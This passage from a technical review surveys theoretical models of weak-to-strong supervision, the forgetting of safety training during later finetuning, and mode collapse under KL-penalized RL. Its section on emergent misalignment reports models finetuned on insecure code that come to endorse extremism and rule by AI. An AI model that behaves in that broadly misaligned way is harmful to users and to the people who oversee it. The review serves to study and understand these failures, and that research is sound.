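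Burns and colleagues saw such a reversal in language models. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often peaked well before the end of a single pass over the data. Stopping at the peak raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding the peak required correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. On the language tasks, using agreement with the supervisor's labels to choose when to stop lost 10 of the 15 points.

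Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting the number of training steps. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a linear student with the same features as its supervisor, trained without a penalty or early stopping. When the variances of the inputs fall off as a power law, this student can outperform its supervisor, but only with an intermediate number of supervisor labels. With too few labels it misses the signal, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. In some cases, the student outperforms its supervisor in two separate ranges of label counts. They point to a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more labels from a weaker language model eventually removed the student's advantage.

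Whether a student must stop training early depends on how much supervision it gets. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that early stopping works for a nonlinear student, but notes that it is not strictly required when the number of examples is finite. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification that also give a reason to avoid excessive training, and that show the supervisor's quality limits how well the student can do.

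### How good must the pretrained start be?

In the linear model, the student gains something whatever its starting weights. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a harder task in which the starting weights are decisive. Teacher, supervisor and student each apply the same function f to a weighted sum of the inputs, using a weight vector of length 1. The Hermite expansion of f has no linear or quadratic component (for example, f(z) = z³ − 3z). A student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, even if the labels are correct.

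Pretraining again finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the teacher's weights v\*, finetuning can work. Yao and colleagues proved that there is a threshold τ such that, whenever the student's weights w have an overlap of at least τ with v\*,

gradient · (w − v\*) ≥ μ|w − v\*|² − φ|w − v\*|.

Here μ measures the pull towards the correct weights and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's mistakes distort the gradient. The pull is sure to win as long as the student is further than φ/μ from the target. Given a small enough φ and learning rate, the expected squared distance after T examples is at most

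k(2 − 2τ) + (1 − k)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), with k = (1 − δμ/d)^T,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The learning rate is δ/d, and G limits the size of the random gradients. Training gradually replaces the starting distance with a floor, one part of which comes from random gradients and the other from the supervisor's systematic errors.

The bound shows that the student stays near the target, but not that it beats the supervisor. At the supervisor's weights, the training gradient is zero. If those weights have an overlap above τ, the inequality places them within φ/μ of the target, so the floor is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. The theorem can therefore guarantee that the student beats the supervisor only if the supervisor's overlap is below τ, and a small φ is unlikely with such a supervisor. The proved region is also tiny, extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target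 for three example functions, which means an overlap above 0.99. Yao and colleagues report that the real region reaches about 50 degrees, but that angle corresponds to the overlap of 0.65 they chose for the test, so it does not show where the region ends.

The simulations used the cubic with 200 dimensions and a supervisor whose overlap with the target was 0.5, a distance of 1. After 30 steps, only students whose pretrained direction had a large enough overlap beat the supervisor. Over 2,000 steps at a lower learning rate, a student that started at an overlap of 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error.

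A student with an overlap above 0.5 is closer to the target than the supervisor before finetuning begins, so in these results a student's lead over the supervisor may not come from finetuning. A better test is the experiment in which Yao and colleagues varied the learning rate, because it included a student that started farther from the target than the supervisor, with an overlap of 0.4 and a distance of 1.10. At learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, finetuning on the supervisor's flawed labels made this student better than the supervisor. Above about 0.01, every student failed, regardless of its starting overlap.

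When Yao and colleagues varied the overlap between the pretrained direction and the target, the final error fell smoothly and at some point crossed the supervisor's level. They call this a phase transition, but it is a crossover, and the threshold τ is a condition that the proof needs, not the point where behaviour changes. The error did drop abruptly when they changed how strongly the inputs vary along the pretrained direction. This drop carries over from pretraining, which cannot detect the direction at all below the BBP transition.

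### Checkpoints of two language models

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. Unlike the solvable model, these tests used alignment data, which consisted of pairs of answers in which one is more helpful or more harmless. Supervisors with about one billion parameters labelled 4,000 pairs, and the students made one training pass over them. Early checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than the supervisor. In later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the supervisor's and eventually fluctuated without improving further.

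The theory predicts this order of events, but almost any theory predicts that a barely pretrained model makes a poor student. Each family was tested at only one student size, so the curves cannot show whether the rise is a sharp transition.

The students' accuracy also correlated with how well a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from the checkpoint's internal activations. Over the first 50 checkpoints, this measure explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 26% to 45% for pretraining loss. Some of this correlation follows from the setup, since the students were themselves linear readouts on frozen features.

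### Are human errors easier to imitate?

The main objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a weak model's errors may differ in kind from human errors. A strong model pretrained on human text probably represents human judgement well, including typical misjudgements, but it has had little reason to learn how a small language model goes wrong. It may therefore imitate human errors more easily than a weak model's, in which case the experiments would overestimate how far a strong model can surpass a human supervisor.

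In the linear model, stopping early brings the student closer to the target than the supervisor is only if s · e < |e|², where s is the student's initial error and e is the supervisor's error. This means the student must not already share too much of the supervisor's error. If pretraining has left the student with the same misconception as its supervisor, plus some errors of its own, it will not surpass the supervisor at any stopping time.

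How much of the supervisor's error the student learns also depends on the strength of the features. Suppose the features carrying the correct signal have variance 1 and those carrying the supervisor's errors have variance 0.01. Gradient descent learns each at a speed proportional to its variance, so by the time the student has learned 99% of the signal, it has learned only 5% of the errors. If the error features also had variance 1, it would have learned 99% of the errors too.

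In reply, Burns and colleagues point out that researchers can vary the type of error and study its effect. In their first such experiments, errors that were harder to imitate led to larger gains. But even when errors were easy to imitate, adding a loss term that rewards the student's own confident predictions, including ones that contradict the labels, could help. On the language tasks, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

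The reply shows that the problem can be studied, but it does not answer the core of the objection. In the original experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, and Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones. That advantage might disappear with human supervisors. Rewarding confidence also relies on the student's first guess being right, and if the student has absorbed a human misconception, it would strengthen the mistake.

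## Does finetuning on a second task erase what the first one taught?

Most networks use the same weights for different tasks, unlike the RL model with its separate skills, so learning one task can damage another. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It matters for alignment because a model may be finetuned again after safety training. A company that adapts the model to customer service, for example, changes the same weights that make it decline harmful requests. Even harmless data can weaken safety training. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that after finetuning on harmless data in nine languages, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models complied with unsafe prompts up to four times as often in some settings.

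### A linear student with two teachers

*Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) solves the simplest case, in which a one-layer linear student learns from teacher 1 and then from teacher 2, seeing each example once. Each task uses only some of the input coordinates, and the two tasks share a fraction p of all coordinates. The teachers' weight vectors have overlap q.

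Training on task 2 changes only the weights of the coordinates that task 2 uses, and these end up equal to teacher 2's. If the inputs have variance 1 and the teachers have length 1, half the mean squared error on task 1 therefore rises from zero to

p(1 − q).

The student forgets task 1 only if the two tasks share inputs and disagree about them. If the tasks share all coordinates and q = 0.2, the student's final error on task 1 is 0.8. It would have done better with no training, since always answering zero gives an error of 0.5.

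Asanuma and colleagues also found an overshoot, in which the error on task 1 rises above its final level and then partly recovers. The student's average path from teacher 1 to teacher 2 is a straight line, along which the error can only rise. The overshoot must therefore come from the noise in single-example updates, which fades as the student learns task 2.

### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

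In a two-layer network, forgetting does not always decrease as the teachers become more similar. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) extended the Saad–Solla equations to a student with two hidden units and two teachers with one hidden unit each. The student uses the same first-layer weights for both tasks but has a separate readout for each, so forgetting comes only from changes to the first layer.

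The student forgets task 1 most when the teachers' weight vectors are partly correlated. If the vectors are orthogonal, it remembers task 1 well. If they are identical, its error on task 1 rises quickly after the switch but then settles at a fairly low level. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can use a separate hidden unit for each of two orthogonal teachers, while correlated teachers are harder to separate. Correlation also speeds up early learning of the second task, but students with correlated teachers then get stuck on a plateau, and only those with nearly orthogonal teachers escape. A student with random initial weights would have learned the same second teacher without trouble.

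Tasks can also resemble each other in how they combine features (readout similarity). Lee and colleagues studied this in very wide networks, where they had to rely on simulations. For a given total of feature similarity and readout similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal.

### LoRA after a change of teacher

A network finetuned with LoRA can still forget its first task, even though LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, because the network's output depends on the sum of those weights and the correction LoRA adds. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) calculated when this happens.

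Their student first learns from teacher 1 by ordinary training. Its first-layer weights J_s and its readout for task 1 then freeze, and it learns from teacher 2 through a new readout and a correction of rank L:

J = J_s + (γ/√L) · B A.

The order parameters are again inner products of weight vectors, divided by the input dimension.

| Order parameter | Vectors compared | During task 2 |
|---|---|---|
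| Q | student units with each other | frozen |
| R and U | student units with teacher 1 and teacher 2 | frozen |
| Φ | LoRA directions (rows of A) with each other | changes |
| Ξ | LoRA directions with frozen student units | changes |
| Λ and Γ | LoRA directions with teacher 1 and teacher 2 | change |

Together with the entries of B and the new readout, these numbers determine the errors on both tasks. For example, the corrected student's inner products with teacher 1 are R + (γ/√L) · BΛᵀ. Even if Λ is zero, the correction can still cause forgetting, because it adds a random amount to the student's sums through Φ. Marchetta and colleagues derived the equations for LoRA, and simulations with 1,000 input dimensions matched them closely. Goldt and colleagues proved that equations of this type are exact for ordinary training.

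In the main example, the student has ten hidden units, each teacher has five, and the LoRA correction has rank 5. LoRA reaches a similar error on task 2 to full finetuning, though it starts more slowly because A begins at zero. It also forgets less, but only if the first stage ends before the student's units have specialized on teacher 1's units. After that, LoRA reuses the specialized units and forgets as much as full finetuning. If this carried over to language models, LoRA would protect the behaviour they had learned most thoroughly no better than full finetuning does.

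Before specialization, forgetting under both methods is greatest when the two teachers are moderately similar. Increasing the rank helps the student learn task 2 up to a rank of about five, the number of units in teacher 2, but forgetting keeps increasing beyond that. After specialization, forgetting decreases as the teachers become more similar, when the methods are compared at equal progress on task 2.

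A low rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but it doesn't prevent changes that interfere with task 1. Marchetta and colleagues therefore froze the hidden units with the largest readout weights for task 1. This greatly reduced forgetting, even after specialization, and the student still learned task 2. Freezing random units or the least important ones worked much worse.

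The same ranking appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet-18 that learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 images and then 10 new ones. Full finetuning caused the most forgetting, LoRA caused less, and LoRA with frozen units caused the least. Marchetta and colleagues did not test language models. They cite earlier evidence that LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full finetuning but can cause more over a long sequence of tasks.

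Separate readouts make these models hard to apply to safety training, because a language model has a single output layer and receives no label marking a prompt as part of safety training or later finetuning. At a similarity of 1, Marchetta and colleagues' two teachers have the same features but opposite readout weights, so every correct answer to task 2 is the negative of the correct answer to task 1. A student with one readout would have to unlearn task 1 completely to learn task 2. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless finetuning did its damage mostly on the output side. The model's internal representation of safety survived, but changes in late layers disrupted its link to refusal.

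### A theory of safety loss after harmless finetuning

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that choosing weight changes that avoid the directions on which safety depends can fail to protect it, even if the first step avoids those directions perfectly. (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, who studied overtraining, are a different group.) Their theory expands the effects of finetuning around the starting weights and applies only near them. It does not use a teacher-student model.

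A network with two weights shows the mechanism. The finetuning task needs weight a, while safety depends on weight s and worsens by λs²/2 when s moves away from zero. Let the finetuning loss be

−a − κas,

with both weights starting at zero. At first the gradient with respect to s is zero, so only a moves, and after a short time t it equals about t. But the loss now pushes s with a force of κa = κt, so s grows to κt²/2, and the loss of safety is

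λκ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time t multiplies the damage by 16, so an early check may miss it. If the gradient had pointed along s from the start, the damage would grow only as t² but would be visible sooner.

Springer, Lee and colleagues proved the general version for gradient descent with very small steps. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the damage to safety early in training, under three conditions: safety depends strongly on only a few weight directions, the initial gradient is nearly orthogonal to those directions, and the curvature of the finetuning loss bends the path towards them. They call the damage inevitable, but they proved this only under these conditions.

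To test the theory, they finetuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured harmful answers to 520 prompts. To check the condition on safety directions, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions in any model.

They also scored how much each finished weight change affected the safety directions. Under full finetuning, the score was higher for two harmful datasets, risky financial advice and bad medical advice, than for ordinary summaries and mathematics problems. But it was not clearly higher for a set of 100 harmless instructions that damaged safety, which was the case that most needed explaining. These instructions had been chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship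 with harm. Measuring the curvature required too much computation, and neither experiment tested the fourth-power law.

Other work disputes the idea that safety occupies a small, fragile region of the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that alignment training makes safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, an empirical study of weight directions, rejects the idea of a separate safety subspace in its title. If safety and useful skills share the same directions, freezing those directions to protect safety would also make finetuning less effective.

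### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting could explain why a finetuned model stops refusing harmful requests, but it does not obviously explain why a model trained to write insecure code would start to endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that finetuning on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's average alignment score from 93 to 42 out of 100, while secure code left it at 94. Qwen3's score fell from 93 to 61 with insecure code and to 82 with secure code, so part of its decline did not depend on the code being insecure.

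One explanation is that the model adopts a different character. Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used RL to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model then sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy". Another explanation is that training finds a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that models can learn to give bad answers only in the narrow domain, but that the broad solution is more stable and efficient.

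Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for causes in the training process, the original model and the data. They used LoRA to finetune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and, in some experiments, Phi-4. The datasets contained insecure code, bad advice on finance, medicine or car maintenance, and chemistry answers from an internet forum. Other language models scored the finetuned models' answers to up to 1,414 unrelated questions.

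Broad misalignment generally increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could avoid this by searching for runs that had learned the financial data better than another run and were still better aligned. The largest alignment advantage was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but it shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so most of the original gap was probably noise. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, on one model and one dataset.

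Questions that got more harmful answers from the pretrained model also tended to get them after finetuning, but the average correlation was only 0.3. The original models' internal activations on a question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. Even the forum's highest-rated chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones.

Finetuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions. The more an unrelated prompt had in common with the training prompts before finetuning, the more similar its shift was to theirs. This relationship explained 84% of the variation in a middle layer, compared with 3% for random directions, but only 26% in the last layer. The result supports the idea that narrow training spreads through shared features. But the measure compares shifts with each other, so it doesn't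 show that the shared features cause harmful answers. The activation experiments covered only Qwen models.

### Is there a solvable model of emergent misalignment?

No published solvable model seems to derive the effect from pretraining and narrow finetuning. The nearest result is a theorem by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, about how much finetuning on a few examples must change other answers. It covers a squared-error loss and weights that stay close to their starting values. Up to a constant, the average squared change in other answers is at least

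(γr/σ)².

Here r is the size of the change that the examples require, and σ is the maximum sensitivity of their answers to the weights. γ measures how strongly the weight directions used by the examples also affect other inputs, based on the direction with the weakest effect. The bound therefore weakens as the number of examples grows.

In a linear model, finetuning on one prompt can change the answers to others because the prompts share a component. Suppose every prompt is a vector of length 1, a component common to all prompts makes up a share s of its squared length, and the rest is orthogonal to every other prompt. If finetuning changes one answer by δ with the smallest possible weight change, every other answer changes by sδ. With s = 0.8, moving one answer from +1 to −1 moves all the others from +1 to −0.6. Changing only that one answer requires a weight change with five times the squared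 length. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment is the more efficient solution.

The calculation assumes a shared component but doesn't explain why pretraining would link insecure code to extremist politics, which a theory would have to do. Awasthi and colleagues' bound likewise limits only the size of the change, and the change could be harmless. They tested the bound only on linear and simple nonlinear models.

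Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closer to the full effect in a simulation. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences from several domains, with several tasks in each. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, arbitrarily labeled aligned and misaligned. They trained the model to give aligned answers on all tasks, then finetuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and the misalignment spread to other tasks and domains. Since neither kind of answer was harmful, misalignment can spread broadly without a concept of evil. The spread depended more on how similar the tasks were than on how similar the domains were, and it was broader when the model had learned the finetuned task well. Larger language models also showed the stronger dependence on task. The setting may be simple enough to serve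 as a starting point for theory, but Askin and colleagues did not derive equations for it.

A theory would also need reliable observations to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad spread of misalignment is still contested. In Askin and colleagues' language models, training on aligned data from almost any single task and domain reversed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery at first, but attributes it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

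## Does KL-penalized training cause mode collapse by design?

A finetuned model can lose variety without giving any wrong answers. It may solve every geometry problem with coordinates, or tell the same joke whenever someone asks for one. This can happen because the optimum of the KL-penalized objective is itself concentrated on a few answers, or because training ends at a policy more concentrated than the optimum. We can calculate how concentrated the optimum is exactly, because it is the tilted policy for both preference and verifiable rewards. Whether training ends at a more concentrated policy depends on the algorithm, and most results about this concern verifiable rewards.

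### What the optimum does to the odds

For two answers to the same prompt, the tilted policy's normalizer Z cancels out of the odds:

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If two answers earn equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same at every β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 27% of attempts and by a rare method in 3%, and fails in the other 70%. If every correct solution earns a reward of 1, a small β removes nearly all the failures, and the methods end up at about 90% and 10%. The model now uses the rare method more often than before, but it still uses the common one nine times as often, and lowering β further doesn't change that ratio.

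Unequal rewards can make a rare answer more likely than a common one. Suppose the reference policy gives the common answer with probability 0.9 and the rare one with probability 0.1, and the rare answer's reward is higher by 1. The odds in favour of the rare answer are then exp(1/β)/9.

| β | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

The two answers are equally likely at β = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.46. At β = 0.1, the rare answer is about 2,400 times as likely as the common one.

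This change is smooth, but it can look abrupt for long texts, whose reference probabilities often differ by enormous factors. If the reference odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1 instead of 9 to 1, lowering β from about 5% above the balance point to about 5% below it raises the rare answer's probability from under 1% to over 99%. The change would become a true jump only in the limit of infinitely long answers.

### Forward and reverse penalties

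The usual penalty, KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy), is called the reverse KL, and the forward KL swaps the two policies. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mass-covering", which suggests that a forward penalty would keep outputs more diverse. *SAGE* (2026) lists switching to the forward KL among recent attempts to prevent mode collapse, along with removing the penalty.

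GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the textbook intuition does not carry over to RL finetuning. It comes from fitting a model that is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence, so what matters is how diverse the target is. Under the reverse penalty, the target is the tilted policy. Under the forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that it is

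π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the number Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula assumes that the reference policy can produce an answer with the highest reward.) Answers with equal rewards keep their odds here too. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the probability again concentrates on the top-scoring answers. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that both penalties tend to specify concentrated targets in two common situations: when β is small and rewards vary, and when rewards are equal but the reference policy strongly favours one answer.

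However, the targets concentrate at very different rates. In the example above, with β = 0.1, the forward formula favors the rare answer by only about 10 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they call common, the reverse penalty makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely. By their formula, the forward penalty makes it about 200 times as likely. So the choice of penalty matters a great deal when rewards differ slightly, although neither target is diverse in this example.

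"Designed to mode collapse" is a fair description when rewards differ, but less so when they are equal. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers, so it preserves any existing imbalance but doesn't create one. In preference training, a learned reward model almost never gives two good answers the same score, and with a small β, even a meaningless difference makes the optimal policy almost always choose the higher-scoring answer. Collapse at the optimum is therefore a more serious problem for preference training than for mathematics training in which every correct answer gets the same reward.

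### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. The good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor z, and every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

The bonus for rare answers exactly cancels their lower reference probability, so the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. In the example with the two solution methods, the reward for the rare method rises from 1 to 1.22 at β = 0.1.

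A related method, from *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), allows intermediate settings by subtracting γ · log π_ref(y) from the reward of correct answers only. The tilted policy then gives each correct answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 − γ/β. Setting γ = 0 keeps the original odds between correct answers, and γ = β makes them all equally likely.

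To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues first trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. All but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up producing a single number, while many of the runs with MARA produced both about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

Their second experiment was closer to alignment training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions and scored the answers with a different reward model.

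| Training | Score from the second reward model | Average number of distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Ordinary RL hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, and only the forward version of MARA improved on ordinary RL by much more than that. Another measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, fell under every kind of training, including MARA. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found about 4% more molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds, and their structural diversity changed little.

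MARA also has a drawback if the reward is flawed. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it in effect weakens the KL penalty for high-reward answers. The reference policy therefore does less to suppress bad answers that the reward model overrates.

### Collapse during training

In the experiment with 1 and 2, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but apparently not all did. With equal rewards, the optimum never favours the answer that was less likely at the start, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

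Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, without a KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one answer or a thousand. Which of these policies the model ends up with depends on the training dynamics.

The softmax model from the calculation of reward variance shows what happens. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, exact gradient training raises a correct answer's score θ_y at the rate

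π(y) · (probability of failure).

More likely answers therefore gain faster. Let w_y = exp(θ_y) be the weight of answer y before normalization. Then 1/w_y falls at the same speed for every correct answer. The most likely correct answer starts with the smallest 1/w_y, which reaches zero first, so its weight grows without limit while the other weights level off.

Suppose the model initially gives two correct answers probabilities of 20% and 10%, and one wrong answer 70%. The odds between the correct answers then change as follows.

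| Success rate | Odds between the correct answers |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 133 to 1 |

Under the tilted policy, the odds would be 2 to 1 at every success rate. The collapse here is gradual, and the odds stop changing once failures stop.

Actual training relies on samples, which makes the effect less predictable. Lochab and colleagues derive that under GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, the log-odds between two correct answers move on average in favour of the more likely one, at a speed proportional to the difference between their probabilities. An answer that isn't sampled gets no reinforcement. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with probability 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of batches. In their simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one even when all three started equally likely.

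Sampling noise can reduce diversity even after the model stops giving wrong answers. The simplest form of REINFORCE rewards every correct answer it samples, without subtracting the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, and the learning rate is η. Each update raises the log-odds of the first answer by 2η(1 − p) with probability p and lowers them by 2ηp with probability 1 − p. The average change is zero, but the typical change becomes very small when either answer is nearly certain. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk that slows down near the extremes and spends most of its time there.

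*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for models that find paths through a network of nodes. Once the model takes only correct steps, its expected KL divergence from a uniform distribution over those steps never decreases. In the paper's experiment, a one-layer transformer kept perfect accuracy on its training problems but produced fewer and fewer distinct paths, until it gave only one for each problem. Its accuracy on new problems also fell. GRPO would not change the model in this situation, because it makes no update when all sampled answers earn the same reward.

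*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies diversity loss during SFT, presents a stronger theorem, that with several equally good answers and one bad one, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge to a single good answer with probability 1. The proof has a gap, because it derives a lower bound on the average of exp(u), where u is the change in the leading answer's log-odds, but requires an upper bound on the average of exp(−u). The random walk above shows that the theorem's claim is too strong for REINFORCE once no bad answers remain. A walk with bounded steps and no average drift never settles, so the lead can still change, after longer and longer waits. The practical conclusion still holds, because late in training the policy is very likely to be close to a single answer.

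### Does a KL penalty preserve diversity?

Dang and colleagues also proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the probability of each step in a path is proportional to its original probability times an exponential factor that grows with the step's chance of leading to a valid path. They describe the penalty as double-edged because it keeps unlikely but valid steps from either disappearing or becoming common. In their experiments, a stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

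These results agree with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, who describe the theorem by Dang and colleagues as a special case of their own equal-reward rule. The results seem to disagree because diversity has two meanings. A KL penalty preserves full support, meaning every answer the reference policy can give keeps some probability, but it does not produce even coverage. If the reference policy favors one correct answer over another by 99 to 1, the optimum does too, and 37% of batches of 100 correct answers would not contain the rare one.

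The penalty can also remove a sharp transition. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with an unreliable checker as an equation and finds that, without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 if the checker is better than chance and to 1 if it is worse. With any positive β, the share settles at an intermediate value that changes smoothly with the checker's quality.

In practice, a KL penalty may protect diversity less well than the optimum suggests. One reason, which Gai and colleagues modeled, is that correct answers missing from a finite training sample get no reward. With 16 samples, an answer with probability 10% has an 81% chance of being found, compared with 15% for an answer with probability 1%. At β = 0.1, missing an answer lowers its probability relative to the found answers by a factor of about 22,000. The optimum for the estimated rewards can therefore be highly concentrated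 even though the true rewards are equal.

The penalty's pull also fades when it is most needed. In the softmax model, its gradient for an answer is

−β · π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL],

so the pull back towards the reference approaches zero as π(y) does. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators, where the penalty acts only on outputs that the model still samples. There is some evidence of it in language models too. In *ARMOR* (2026), a larger β greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when a model has dropped answers that the reference policy gives. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a larger β delayed the collapse of GRPO training but lowered accuracy.

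Finally, even when all correct answers earn the same reward, the methods that produce them can earn different average rewards. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) treats groups of similar answers as strategies, and proves that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent concentration on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large compared with β. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, and β = 0.01. If training can change only how often the model uses each method, the tilted policy shifts the odds toward the better one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If training can also eliminate each method's failures, the factor is at most 90/80, or 1.125. A language model is probably somewhere in between, because it can learn to avoid some failures but not all. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models eventually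 collapsed even with a KL penalty.

Several alternatives change the objective or the algorithm instead of strengthening the penalty. Lochab and colleagues penalized uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised the chance of solving a competition problem within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step, gives all useful steps the same value, so it keeps using all of them. But it needed a reward for each step, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero when only the final outcome was rewarded.

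### Mode collapse without a reward

Training can reduce diversity even without a reward to maximize. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) studies a simple version of the diffusion models that generate images by gradually removing noise. The model learns from examples, as in pretraining, so it has no reference policy or finetuning stage.

The model estimates the clean example from a noisy input x as b · x plus the output of a small two-layer network. The skip connection b is trained along with the other weights. The model sees each example once, so a few order parameters again follow differential equations. These order parameters measure how strongly the weights overlap with the centres of the data's clusters and with the directions in which the data vary most. Further equations give the distribution of the generated samples. Cui and colleagues derive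 these results in the style of Saad and Solla and do not state them as theorems, but simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed well with them.

In one example, the data had the same covariance as images of handwritten sevens, and the network had two hidden units. The network learned the strongest direction of variation first. When it later learned a second one, the horizontal bar appeared on some of the generated sevens. But the generated samples varied much less than the data.

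Cui and colleagues trace this to the skip connection. In directions that the hidden units do not cover, only b controls how widely the samples spread. If training uses inputs halfway between noise and data, as in this example, b settles at

b = 2Λ/(1 + Λ),

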